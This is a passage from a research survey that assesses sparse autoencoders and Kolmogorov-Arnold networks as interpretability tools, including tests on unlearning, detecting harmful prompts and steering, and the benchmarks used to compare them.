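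The problem is serious for enumerative safety, because a dangerous behaviour could depend on the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It matters much less to someone who wants to find a few interesting directions and test them separately, as Templeton and colleagues did with the bridge feature. The compute measure may also overstate how many features are missing, since shrinkage and other small errors raise the loss even if the SAE has found the right directions.

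By mid-2024, few papers had tested SAEs on downstream tasks against strong baselines. Gao and colleagues tested whether single latents could predict the labels in 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment. The latents did better than single entries in the activation vector, but that is a weak baseline because an ordinary linear probe uses all the entries at once.

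## Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, 2024 to 2026

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to interpret networks that are already trained. In April 2024, a month before Anthropic's results on Claude, *KAN* (Liu, Wang et al., 2024) proposed a network that people could read directly. This Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) was an alternative to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which holds most of the weights in a typical language model. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also campaigns for AI safety, co-wrote the paper.

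### From the theorem to the network

In the 1950s, Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that addition and continuous functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region. In symbols,

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σⱼ gⱼ(Σᵢ hⱼᵢ(xᵢ))

where j runs from 1 to 2n + 1. Multiplication, for example, is ½[(x + y)² − (x² + y²)], which uses only sums, squares and a constant factor. For 3 and 4 it gives half of 49 − 25, or 12. A small KAN that Liu and colleagues trained to multiply found this identity.

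The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem had seemed useless for machine learning because its one-variable functions can be extremely jagged, even fractal, and then no network can learn them in practice. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the theorem's fixed shape, two layers with 2n + 1 units in the middle for n inputs, with any number of layers of any width. They also assumed that most functions that come up in science can be built from smooth pieces. The theorem inspired KANs, but it doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds, so it isn't evidence that they work.

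Where an MLP applies a fixed function σ to a weighted sum, a KAN applies a different learned function φ on every connection and then only adds:

MLP: yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ)

KAN: yⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

Each φ is mainly a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that join at the points of a grid. The software builds it by adding up bumps Bₘ, each of which is zero outside a few neighbouring grid intervals:

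φ(x) = w[b(x) + Σ cₘBₘ(x)]

Training adjusts the coefficients cₘ, which set the heights of the bumps. The fixed curve b(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) makes the network easier to train.

A cubic spline on a grid of G intervals needs G + 3 coefficients, so five intervals need eight. A layer that connects 64 inputs to 64 outputs has 4,096 connections, so it has 4,096 weights in an MLP and 32,768 spline coefficients in a KAN. The difference in computation is larger. According to a formula in *KAN or MLP* by Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), this KAN layer takes 262 arithmetic operations per connection, compared with 2 for the MLP.

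Liu and colleagues argued that a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) can usually be so much smaller than a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that it has an overall advantage. They claimed that KANs are more accurate for their size, improve faster as they grow, avoid forgetting earlier tasks, and let people read off the formula the network has learned.

### Accuracy for a given size

Their most striking result was on the Poisson equation, a standard equation in physics. A KAN with two layers of width 10 solved it with a squared error of about 10⁻⁷, while an MLP with four layers of width 100 had an error of about 10⁻⁵. The KAN had about 100 parameters and the MLP about 10,000. KANs also fitted 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, such as Bessel functions, more accurately than MLPs with the same number of parameters. On equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, the two were about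 equally accurate on average. Liu and colleagues suspected that these equations were too simple for KANs to show an advantage.

All of these tasks involve a known formula or equation, and the comparisons were based on the number of parameters, not the amount of computation. In July 2024, Yu and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on a much wider range of tasks, with the same number of either parameters or arithmetic operations. MLPs usually did better on six of eight general data sets, all eight image data sets, both audio data sets and one of two text data sets. The other text data set had no clear winner.

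KANs did better only at fitting formulas. With equal numbers of parameters, they did better on seven of eight special functions taken from Liu and colleagues' paper. With equal computation, they did better on two, worse on one, and about the same on the rest. Yu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate KANs' advantage when they say KANs are better at formulas whether one matches parameters or computation.

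They also found where the advantage came from by giving ordinary MLPs splines as activation functions. These MLPs matched or beat KANs on every formula and caught up on the two general data sets in this experiment, where plain MLPs had been behind. On images, the splines hardly helped. Learnable curves are therefore useful for some tasks, but a separate curve on each connection, the feature that most distinguishes a KAN from an MLP, added little over one curve per unit. With one curve per unit, a layer of 64 units needs 64 curves instead of 4,096.

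The networks in this study were small, and most trained for only 20 passes through the data. However, the results for four data sets changed little when Yu and colleagues switched to the optimiser that Liu and colleagues had used. In their critical review, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024) also insist on matching parameters and computation, and they too found "substantial discrepancies between theoretical claims and empirical evidence".

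A more recent paper, *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. It compared KANs with MLPs on 12 tables of data, covering problems such as which students drop out and which mushrooms are edible. KANs were more accurate on nine of the 12, and their average lead across all 12 was 1.8 percentage points. But on the nine tables with a single label per row, both networks had two hidden layers of 16 units, so the KANs had about 16 times as many parameters. On the mushroom data, the KAN had 36,760 parameters and took 629 seconds to train, while the MLP had 2,209 and took 2 seconds.

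Toledo and colleagues describe the two set-ups as equal in parameter complexity, but by their own counts the MLPs were much smaller. They also used dropout only in the MLPs. It switched off a random fifth of the units at each training step, which can hurt a network with only 16 units per layer. The study shows that a KAN can beat a much smaller MLP with default settings, but not that anyone with a fixed budget should choose the KAN.

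### Faster scaling

Liu and colleagues based their second claim on a theorem of their own. If a function can be written as a KAN whose curves are all smooth, replacing each curve with a cubic spline on G intervals causes an error of at most CG⁻⁴, where the constant C depends on the function. They proved this by replacing the curves one layer at a time and adding up the errors. Doubling G divides the bound by 16, however many variables the function has.

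Under standard theory for cubic pieces, the error falls only as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters and d is the number of variables. With 100 variables, doubling the number of parameters lowers the error by less than 3%. This slower improvement with more variables is called the "curse of dimensionality", and Liu and colleagues wrote that KANs beat it.

"KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks" supported its theorem with tests on five functions, chosen because a smooth KAN was known to exist for each. The KANs' errors fell almost as fast as predicted, while the MLPs improved slowly and soon levelled off. But the constant C in the theorem's error bound may grow with the number of variables, a question the paper left for later work. Finer grids can also overfit. In one example with 1,000 training points, the error on new data was lowest at about 50 grid intervals and rose as the grid became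 finer.

The theorem also applies only to functions with the right structure. Liu and colleagues cite earlier theories in which other networks that exploit such structure also avoid the curse of dimensionality, though their error falls more slowly. *On the Expressiveness and Spectral Bias of KANs* (Wang, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), co-written by three of the original team, includes a result for a broader class of functions that need not have this structure. The error of a KAN with L layers then falls as L^(−2s/d), where s measures the function's smoothness and d is the number of variables. Adding variables therefore slows the fall in error, as it does for MLPs.

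In the same paper, Wang and colleagues compare what the two networks can express. A KAN can reproduce any MLP with ReLU activations at the same width, using at most twice as many layers and a grid of only two intervals. In the other direction, their construction uses an MLP of width 1,200 to reproduce a KAN of width 10 with cubic splines on five intervals, even when the KAN omits the fixed curve b(x). They don't know whether a smaller deep MLP could do it. KANs with fine grids may therefore represent some functions more compactly than MLPs, but training won't necessarily find those representations.

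Wang and colleagues' results on training are more useful for explaining the tests. If a curve combines a broad wave with a fine ripple, an MLP learns the wave long before the ripple, whereas a KAN learns the two at more similar speeds. For a KAN with a single layer, the loss is bowl-shaped because the output depends linearly on the coefficients. Wang and colleagues proved that this bowl curves by similar amounts in nearly all directions, however fine the grid. They found the same tendency in experiments on deeper KANs.

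Fitting the ripple quickly helps if it is part of the solution to an equation. If the ripple is measurement noise, an MLP's slowness to fit it is an advantage, and a KAN is more likely to overfit. That would fit Yu and colleagues' results, in which KANs did well on exact formulas and badly on most real-world data.

### Forgetting

A network that learns one task and then trains only on another often loses its ability to do the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Liu and colleagues claimed that KANs avoid this because each bump in a spline affects only a small range of inputs. They tested the claim on a curve with five peaks, showing the networks the data for one peak at a time. The KAN kept the earlier peaks and the MLP lost them. Liu and colleagues called the example "extremely simple" and did not know whether the result would carry over to realistic tasks.

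Yu and colleagues trained a KAN and an MLP on handwritten digits, first 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, and finally 6 to 9. With the largest computing budget, the KAN ended with 96% accuracy on the last group and 0% on the other two. The MLP scored 95% on the last group and still scored 50% and 55% on the earlier ones, so its better retention was not due to learning the last group poorly.

Lee, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Still Catastrophically Forget but Differently from MLP*, found that KANs still forget when tasks have overlapping features. In the example with five peaks, each peak has its own stretch of the line and therefore its own coefficients, but pictures of a 2 and a 7 use the same pixels and brightness range, so training on one changes coefficients that the other needs. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, unmodified KANs often forgot more than MLPs, but KANs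 could do better than MLPs when combined with methods designed to prevent forgetting. The local bumps may therefore help, but they don't solve the problem by themselves.

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that few others have studied this problem in KANs. It also introduces a small KAN-based add-on for editing the facts stored in language models over several rounds.

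### Readable formulas

For alignment, the most important claim was that people can understand what a KAN has learned. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with data from the formula exp(sin(πx) + y²). They started with five units in the middle layer and added a penalty that favours few active connections. Software then removed four units that turned out to be useless. The three remaining curves looked like a sine, a square and an exponential. Once the user had set them to those functions, the program trained the remaining constants and printed the correct formula.

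A KAN can also find a simpler form of a formula than its user expects. In relativity, two velocities u and v, as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv), so 0.5 and 0.5 make 0.8. Liu and colleagues expected this formula to need five layers, but two were enough because it equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v), which means the velocities add after a change of scale. Physicists already knew this trick, but someone who did not might have discovered it from the network. The paper's larger examples come from knot theory and the physics of disordered materials.

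In these examples, the inputs already mean something to the user, and the answer is a short formula. Neither is true inside a language model. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) tested how readable KANs remain there. They replaced the MLPs in a small language model with spline KANs, trained it on conversations with a fish character, and examined all 884,736 learned curves. For the 50 most active curves in each layer, they checked whether one of six simple formulas, such as a cubic, fitted almost perfectly. They repeated the check with finer spline grids.

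| Grid intervals | Most active curves that fit a simple formula | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 0.288 |
| 5 | 18.7% | 0.312 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.371 |

With two intervals, every curve is a mixture of the same six basic shapes, so it can't be very complicated. Even before training, about 63% of the most active curves fitted a simple formula. Training made the curves simpler, but much of their readability came from the coarse grid. Alves and Vicente consider the three losses comparable, but the model with ten intervals was clearly worse, so poor training may explain some of its unreadable curves. Poor training is a less likely explanation for the model with five.

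A good fit also describes only a curve's shape. Each output of these layers is the sum of 384 curves, and the inputs are activations in which many features may overlap. Researchers who know that one connection computes a cubic function of activation number 212 still don't know what the model is doing. They would have to work out what the activations represent, which is the problem sparse autoencoders were meant to solve. Alves and Vicente warn against treating the fitted formulas as laws, and say that claims about how the model works would need separate experiments.

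The curves had one practical use, which was pruning the network. Alves and Vicente could delete the least active 20% to 25% of them with almost no increase in loss, but deleting a similar share of an MLP's least active neurons raised its loss about as little.

### Language models and science in 2026

Alves and Vicente also tested whether KANs make language models better. They trained models of about 14 million parameters on 10 million words of text, mostly child-directed and transcribed speech, training each of the main designs ten times. One test measured how often a model preferred the grammatical sentence in each of nearly 60,000 pairs. Two kinds of MLP and the two best kinds of KAN all scored between 62.4% and 63.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The original spline KAN was clearly worse, at about 59%. The best KAN beat the older kind of MLP by 0.7 points, but that MLP came first on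 a supplementary test.

The two competitive KANs replace splines with other curves and share these curves among groups of units. This makes them close to MLPs with learnable activation functions, much like the networks Yu and colleagues used to close the gap in 2024. Their layers were also slow, taking 4.5 and 5.5 times as long as the MLP's on an Nvidia graphics card. The slower one needed almost the same amount of arithmetic as the MLP, but current software handles plain matrix multiplication much more efficiently.

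In a larger test with 286 million parameters, the better of two KANs predicted text less accurately than an MLP after the same number of training steps, and processed 290,000 tokens per second compared with the MLP's 508,000. Each model was trained only once, and fairly briefly, so KANs could still catch up with more training or better software. Large commercial models still use MLPs, usually a gated variety called SwiGLU. As of late 2026, there is no good evidence that replacing them with KANs would help.

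KANs have done better in science. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) cites at least 299 sources, including applications to the equations of cosmology and to floating structures at sea, and a design for memory chips that run KANs. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate, but the best KAN trained significantly faster and was much smaller than the best MLPs, which had 11 hidden layers. A KAN may therefore suit engineers who need a small model.

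Other favourable results are much weaker. *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports a squared error of 15 for a KAN trained to cube numbers, compared with 2,600 for an MLP. But a single cubic spline can represent x³ exactly, so the KAN was almost certain to do better on this test.

Liu and colleagues later narrowed their claims. In their 2024 abstract, they wrote that KANs outperform MLPs in accuracy and interpretability. When they presented the paper in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, they limited this claim in the new abstract to "small-scale AI + Science tasks" and acknowledged in the published version that KANs train slowly. They were more ambitious in their slides, where they asked whether the theorem might lead to "An Alternative to today's AI?"

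The original broad claim did not hold up, but KANs are not a fad by the definition used here, because people outside the original team still use them and publish new variants. Formula fitting and some scientific computing are the best candidates for lasting use. The case for these uses would be stronger if more studies of them included an MLP with spline activations as a baseline.

### Reception among alignment researchers

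Enthusiasm for KANs was very high across machine learning as a whole. In March 2026, Paper Digest, which ranks research papers by influence, placed the KAN paper third among all those from ICLR 2025. Alignment researchers paid much less attention. On 1 May 2024, Gunnar_Zarncke (2024) posted the paper's abstract on LessWrong, a forum where many of them discuss new work. The post has 18 points and 15 comments. The Alignment Forum's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* page also listed the post.

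Several commenters were sceptical from the start. One, who had written a review of the paper, called it "more hype than substance" and argued that it hardly uses the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem, that KANs are MLPs with splines as activation functions, and that they don't beat the curse of dimensionality any more than MLPs do. Two months later, experiments by Yu and colleagues supported the point about splines. Another commenter rightly asked what "faster scaling" means if each parameter takes more computation. Anyone could have raised these objections from the paper alone, so KANs are a useful case for judging early warning signs.

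Readers were more divided about forgetting. One found the claim fascinating. Others, including the writer Gwern Branwen, replied that forgetting is no longer a real problem for large models pretrained on huge amounts of text, so the claim would matter little even if it were true. The first reader still suspected that forgetting limits how much a small language model can learn.

Someone also asked whether publishing the paper had been dangerous, since alignment researchers often worry about ideas that could speed up AI. The replies were mostly dismissive. One commenter pointed out that Liu and colleagues had not shown that KANs could replace MLPs, and another guessed that Tegmark would consider a more powerful but more interpretable network good on balance. Someone else asked how KANs differ from what sparse autoencoders attempt to do. Nobody answered that part of the comment, although it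 was probably the most relevant question for alignment.

Little safety research on KANs seems to have followed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Adler, Loevenich and colleagues replace a language model's MLPs with KAN layers and extract features with sparse autoencoders. Alves and Vicente's study is also relevant to interpretability, but it appeared more than two years after the original KAN paper, and they knew of no earlier controlled study of what the curves learn inside a language model. If many alignment researchers had taken up KANs, somebody would probably have done this basic work sooner.

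One likely reason is that probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders work on models that companies have already trained, whereas a KAN has to be part of the model from the beginning. To use KANs for safety, alignment researchers would have had to persuade AI companies to build their largest models from slower parts that had shown no gain in quality.

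## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods, 2024 to 2026

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check directly whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found them. But if SAEs split activations into the concepts that a model uses, they should help people remove dangerous knowledge, detect harmful requests or change a model's replies. From late 2024, several groups compared SAEs with simpler existing methods on these tasks, and the simpler methods did better in most of the comparisons.

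### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make two small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. A model can get a quarter of these right by guessing, so for each model they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for one of the models.

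The researchers looked for sparse autoencoder latents that were often active on hazardous biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia, and set them to a negative value wherever they activated. Setting a latent to zero was ineffective. In one example, the latent represented natural selection and adaptation, and the question was about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99% when the latent was set to zero, but gave a wrong answer just as confidently when it was set to about −20. The −20 setting hardly changed the model's loss on ordinary text.

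The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model to distort its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on other text. Changing several latents at once removed about as much knowledge as RMU did. It damaged the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history more than RMU did, but it raised the loss on web text less. After RMU, one of the models answered "A" to 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before.

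Farrell and colleagues also replaced the latents' directions with random ones, so that the SAE still determined when to intervene but not how. This greatly weakened the effect in Gemma 2 but made no difference in the older Gemma model, apparently because the SAE there served to detect biology content and almost any large change to the activations would have ruined the answer. They concluded that either SAEs or the intervention would have to change a lot for the method to succeed. Since then, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) has reported success with a conditional version of the intervention, and *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) has studied the effect of the number of latents.

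### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released the Gemma Scope SAEs, tested SAEs on detecting prompts with harmful intent, a task on which it expected them to have an advantage. Some of these prompts contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*.

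An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can pick up patterns that hold only in its training data. A probe that uses a few SAE latents, each standing for one concept, seemed less likely to do this. The team therefore trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other data sets, with different jailbreaks. The test prompts also included some that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

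The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. About 20 latents together fit it and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The Gemma Scope SAEs had been trained on web text, not conversations, so the team also fine-tuned them on chats, which closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chats did no better. In another test, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation. This lowered the AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. The SAEs were evidently losing information that a probe needs to generalise.

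The set-up favoured the linear probe in some ways. The probe was nearly perfect, so the SAE could at best have tied with it. The team had also used SAEs to clean the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Removing such differences helped the linear probe too, since it would presumably have learned the same shortcut otherwise.

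### Probes under difficult conditions

Any single task might suit SAEs badly. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 data sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines were logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and four other standard classifiers, all trained on the original activations.

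Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. For each data set, they chose the method that did best on separate validation data and recorded its score on the test data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. Picking the best of many SAE probes after looking at the test results would have overstated how well SAEs perform. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and adding SAE probes to the options lowered the average test score slightly.

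They had not expected SAEs to help much in such easy conditions, so they made the task harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings.

Eight data sets also used a different kind of text for testing than for training. One task was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A latent for living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when they were translated into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Anthropic's latent for the Golden Gate Bridge had worked in many languages, so latents seem to differ a lot in how general they are.

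In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones on a single data set. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a weak baseline can produce such a result. SAE probes won on 2.2% of data sets when every method used only the last token of the prompt. They won on 19.6% when they could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt while the baselines still used only the last token. That share fell to 8.7% when one baseline could also use the whole prompt, with learned weights for the tokens.

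Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, later designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the main tests at the layer where the baselines did best, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. They also acknowledge that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a list of the model's true features might help a probe only slightly.

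### Steering and AxBench

The most memorable SAE demonstration, the version of Claude that described itself as a bridge, had used steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with other ways of getting a concept into a model's replies, including asking for it. The concepts, 500 for each layer tested, came from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so the SAE supposedly had a latent for every one. For the methods that needed training examples, a language model wrote 144 per concept, half with the concept and half without.

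To measure steering, they gave Gemma 2 ordinary instructions and had another language model rate each reply from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which is 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent, relevant reply that never mentions the concept therefore gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. For each concept, they chose the best of 14 steering strengths on five instructions and reported the score on five others. They also measured how well each method detected the concept in a text.

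| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Steering vector (difference of averages) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
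| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

SAE steering scored less than a fifth as high as prompting. The plain steering vector also scored far below prompting, so most of this gap is not specific to SAEs. The linear probe was excellent at detection but steered even worse than the SAE.

The detection results suggest a problem with the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the published labels and used the training examples to choose a latent, the SAE's AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap to the best method. The SAE often had a suitable latent, but the label was attached to a different one. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. However, using training examples to choose latents did not improve steering, and detection was still only about as good as counting words.

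### Better labels and better latents

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the machine-written labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They calculated how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, dropped rare tags and latents with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

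With tags from several of the eleven sites used, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score but still trailed prompting. The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly disappeared on the concept rating alone. The latents usually brought up the topic the tag named, so most of the remaining gap must have come from replies that were less fluent or less relevant.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results are good evidence that AxBench underestimated what SAE latents can do, but they didn't test LoRA on the same concepts. They took its score from AxBench, where the concepts were a random sample, and compared it with the score of their best-matched latents on simpler topics. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than it had on AxBench, and LoRA might have too. The latents they selected steered better than random ones even under the old labels, so part of the gain came from choosing better latents.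 They also write that AxBench applied one steering strength to all latents, but this can't explain the improvement because Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept.

The procedure also needs labelled texts, so it loses one of the attractions of SAEs. Anyone who has such texts could use them to build a probe or a steering vector directly. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for products, and call it a form of "controlled damage" to the model. They consider it useful in research, where successful steering confirms that a feature's label is right.

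For steering, choosing latents by their effects matters more than choosing readable ones. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's label score with its steering score. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with the better label score also steered better roughly 65% of the time. They then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence about the next token. This raised steering scores by 52.5% on average over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation between label scores and steering vanished.

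### Random networks and random directions

Label scores have a more basic weakness, which is that they can fail to distinguish trained models from random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), an updated version of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied the weight-randomisation check from saliency maps to SAEs. The study trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE, then used the labels to judge whether each latent was actually active on marked tokens in a set of texts.

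In many settings, trained and random models scored similarly, especially the larger models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random embedding (the list of numbers that represents it at the input) each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The random networks must therefore carry information about the text. Even a random network produces similar activations whenever the word "file" appears, so a latent for "file" describes that network correctly. Yona and Greenfeld had made a similar objection to the saliency check.

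Latents in the later layers of trained models were less tied to single words, as one would expect if the model builds up more abstract concepts, while those in random models still responded to one or a few words. The label scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore criticize the scores, but they agree that some latents clearly come from what the model has learned.

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Each 100-dimensional activation combined, on average, 20 of 3,200 random directions. The Conjecture team had succeeded on similar data in 2022, but with only two directions per dimension instead of 32. Korznikov and colleagues made the task easier in one respect by giving each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct number of active ones.

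When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although their reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations. For BatchTopK, only 3 of 3,200 features had a close match. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. A rare feature contributes little to the average reconstruction error, so training barely penalises an SAE for missing it. This is worrying for safety because dangerous behaviour may also be rare.

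TopK's success in the easier setting shows that the features could be found, so the other designs' failure was not inevitable. The result also depends on how realistic the data are. Real features are correlated, and nobody knows how many a language model has per dimension.

Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models to compare normal SAEs with partly random ones. In one version, the latents' directions were random and stayed fixed while the rest of the SAE trained. In another, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. A "soft-frozen" version started with random directions and let them change, but kept their cosine similarity to the starting directions at 0.8 or higher. The partly random SAEs came close to the normal ones on label scores (0.87 vs. 0.90), on classifying texts with a single latent (0.69 vs. 0.72),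 and on editing facts (0.73 vs. 0.72). The editing test checks, for example, whether someone can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak.

The soft-frozen version, which produced the closest matches overall, is much less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions have a similarity near zero, so a direction can still learn a lot within this limit. Completely fixed directions did clearly worse on some tests, including editing facts. With one design, they accounted for 58% of the variation in activations, compared with 85% for the normal SAE and 79% for the soft-frozen one.

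In SAEs with 73,728 latents, fixed random directions did as well as learned ones at classifying texts with a single latent. With that many latents, some will match almost any simple topic by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Clearly beating the partly random versions would be better evidence that an SAE has learned features than a high score alone.

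### Doubts about the benchmarks

Developers usually compare new SAEs on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin checked these tests in three ways. He ran each test five times on the same SAE to see how much the score varied by chance. He also tracked scores as SAEs trained, since training should generally improve them, and compared scores with the SAEs' true quality on artificial data with known features.

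Two tests, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, failed badly. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents linked to gender. On artificial data, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether switching off the latents for one category, such as a profession, affects only the classifier for that category. At the standard setting, its scores were unrelated to how closely an SAE's directions matched the true features. At some settings, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained, which would mean that untrained SAEs are better than trained ones.

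Most of the other tests were too noisy to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured only how well the SAE reconstructed activations. If a developer trains each variant only once, one may score highest because of a lucky random start. Many of the small improvements that researchers reported after 2023 are therefore uncertain.

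The most reliable test in the collection uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 data sets, which gives their negative results some extra weight. However, a test can rank SAEs consistently and still be a poor measure of their usefulness. Even on artificial data, a similar test distinguished poorly between good and mediocre SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average match between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across SAEs.

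Averaging label scores over latents can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE with thousands of latents for specific word pairs and a few unreadable latents that do all the reconstruction. Its average label score would be excellent. They recommend giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

### Labels, training, metrics or the method

Bad labels explain much of the SAEs' poor detection score on AxBench and part of their poor steering. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". But labels can't explain the failures at probing, because the latents for the SAE probes were selected using training examples, not labels.

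The way SAEs were trained explains some of those failures. Training on chat data closed half the gap in detecting harmful intent, and TopK's results on artificial data show how much the choice of design can matter. However, the DeepMind team tried several ways of training SAEs on chats, and none did noticeably better than the others.

Faulty metrics can lead developers to spend months improving a score that doesn't matter. But they can't be why SAEs did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent, because the team measured detection performance directly.

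The remaining shortfall may come from the method itself. Many different sets of directions can reconstruct activations accurately from a few latents, so the set an SAE learns isn't guaranteed to match the concepts people care about. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. If so, even a perfect SAE would have failed their test, while a linear probe can combine hundreds of weak clues. They also suggest that the right directions may exist but that their SAEs missed them or learned them badly, which better training might fix. They suspect a mixture of these causes, and the published results don't show how much each contributes.

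### Discovering unknown concepts

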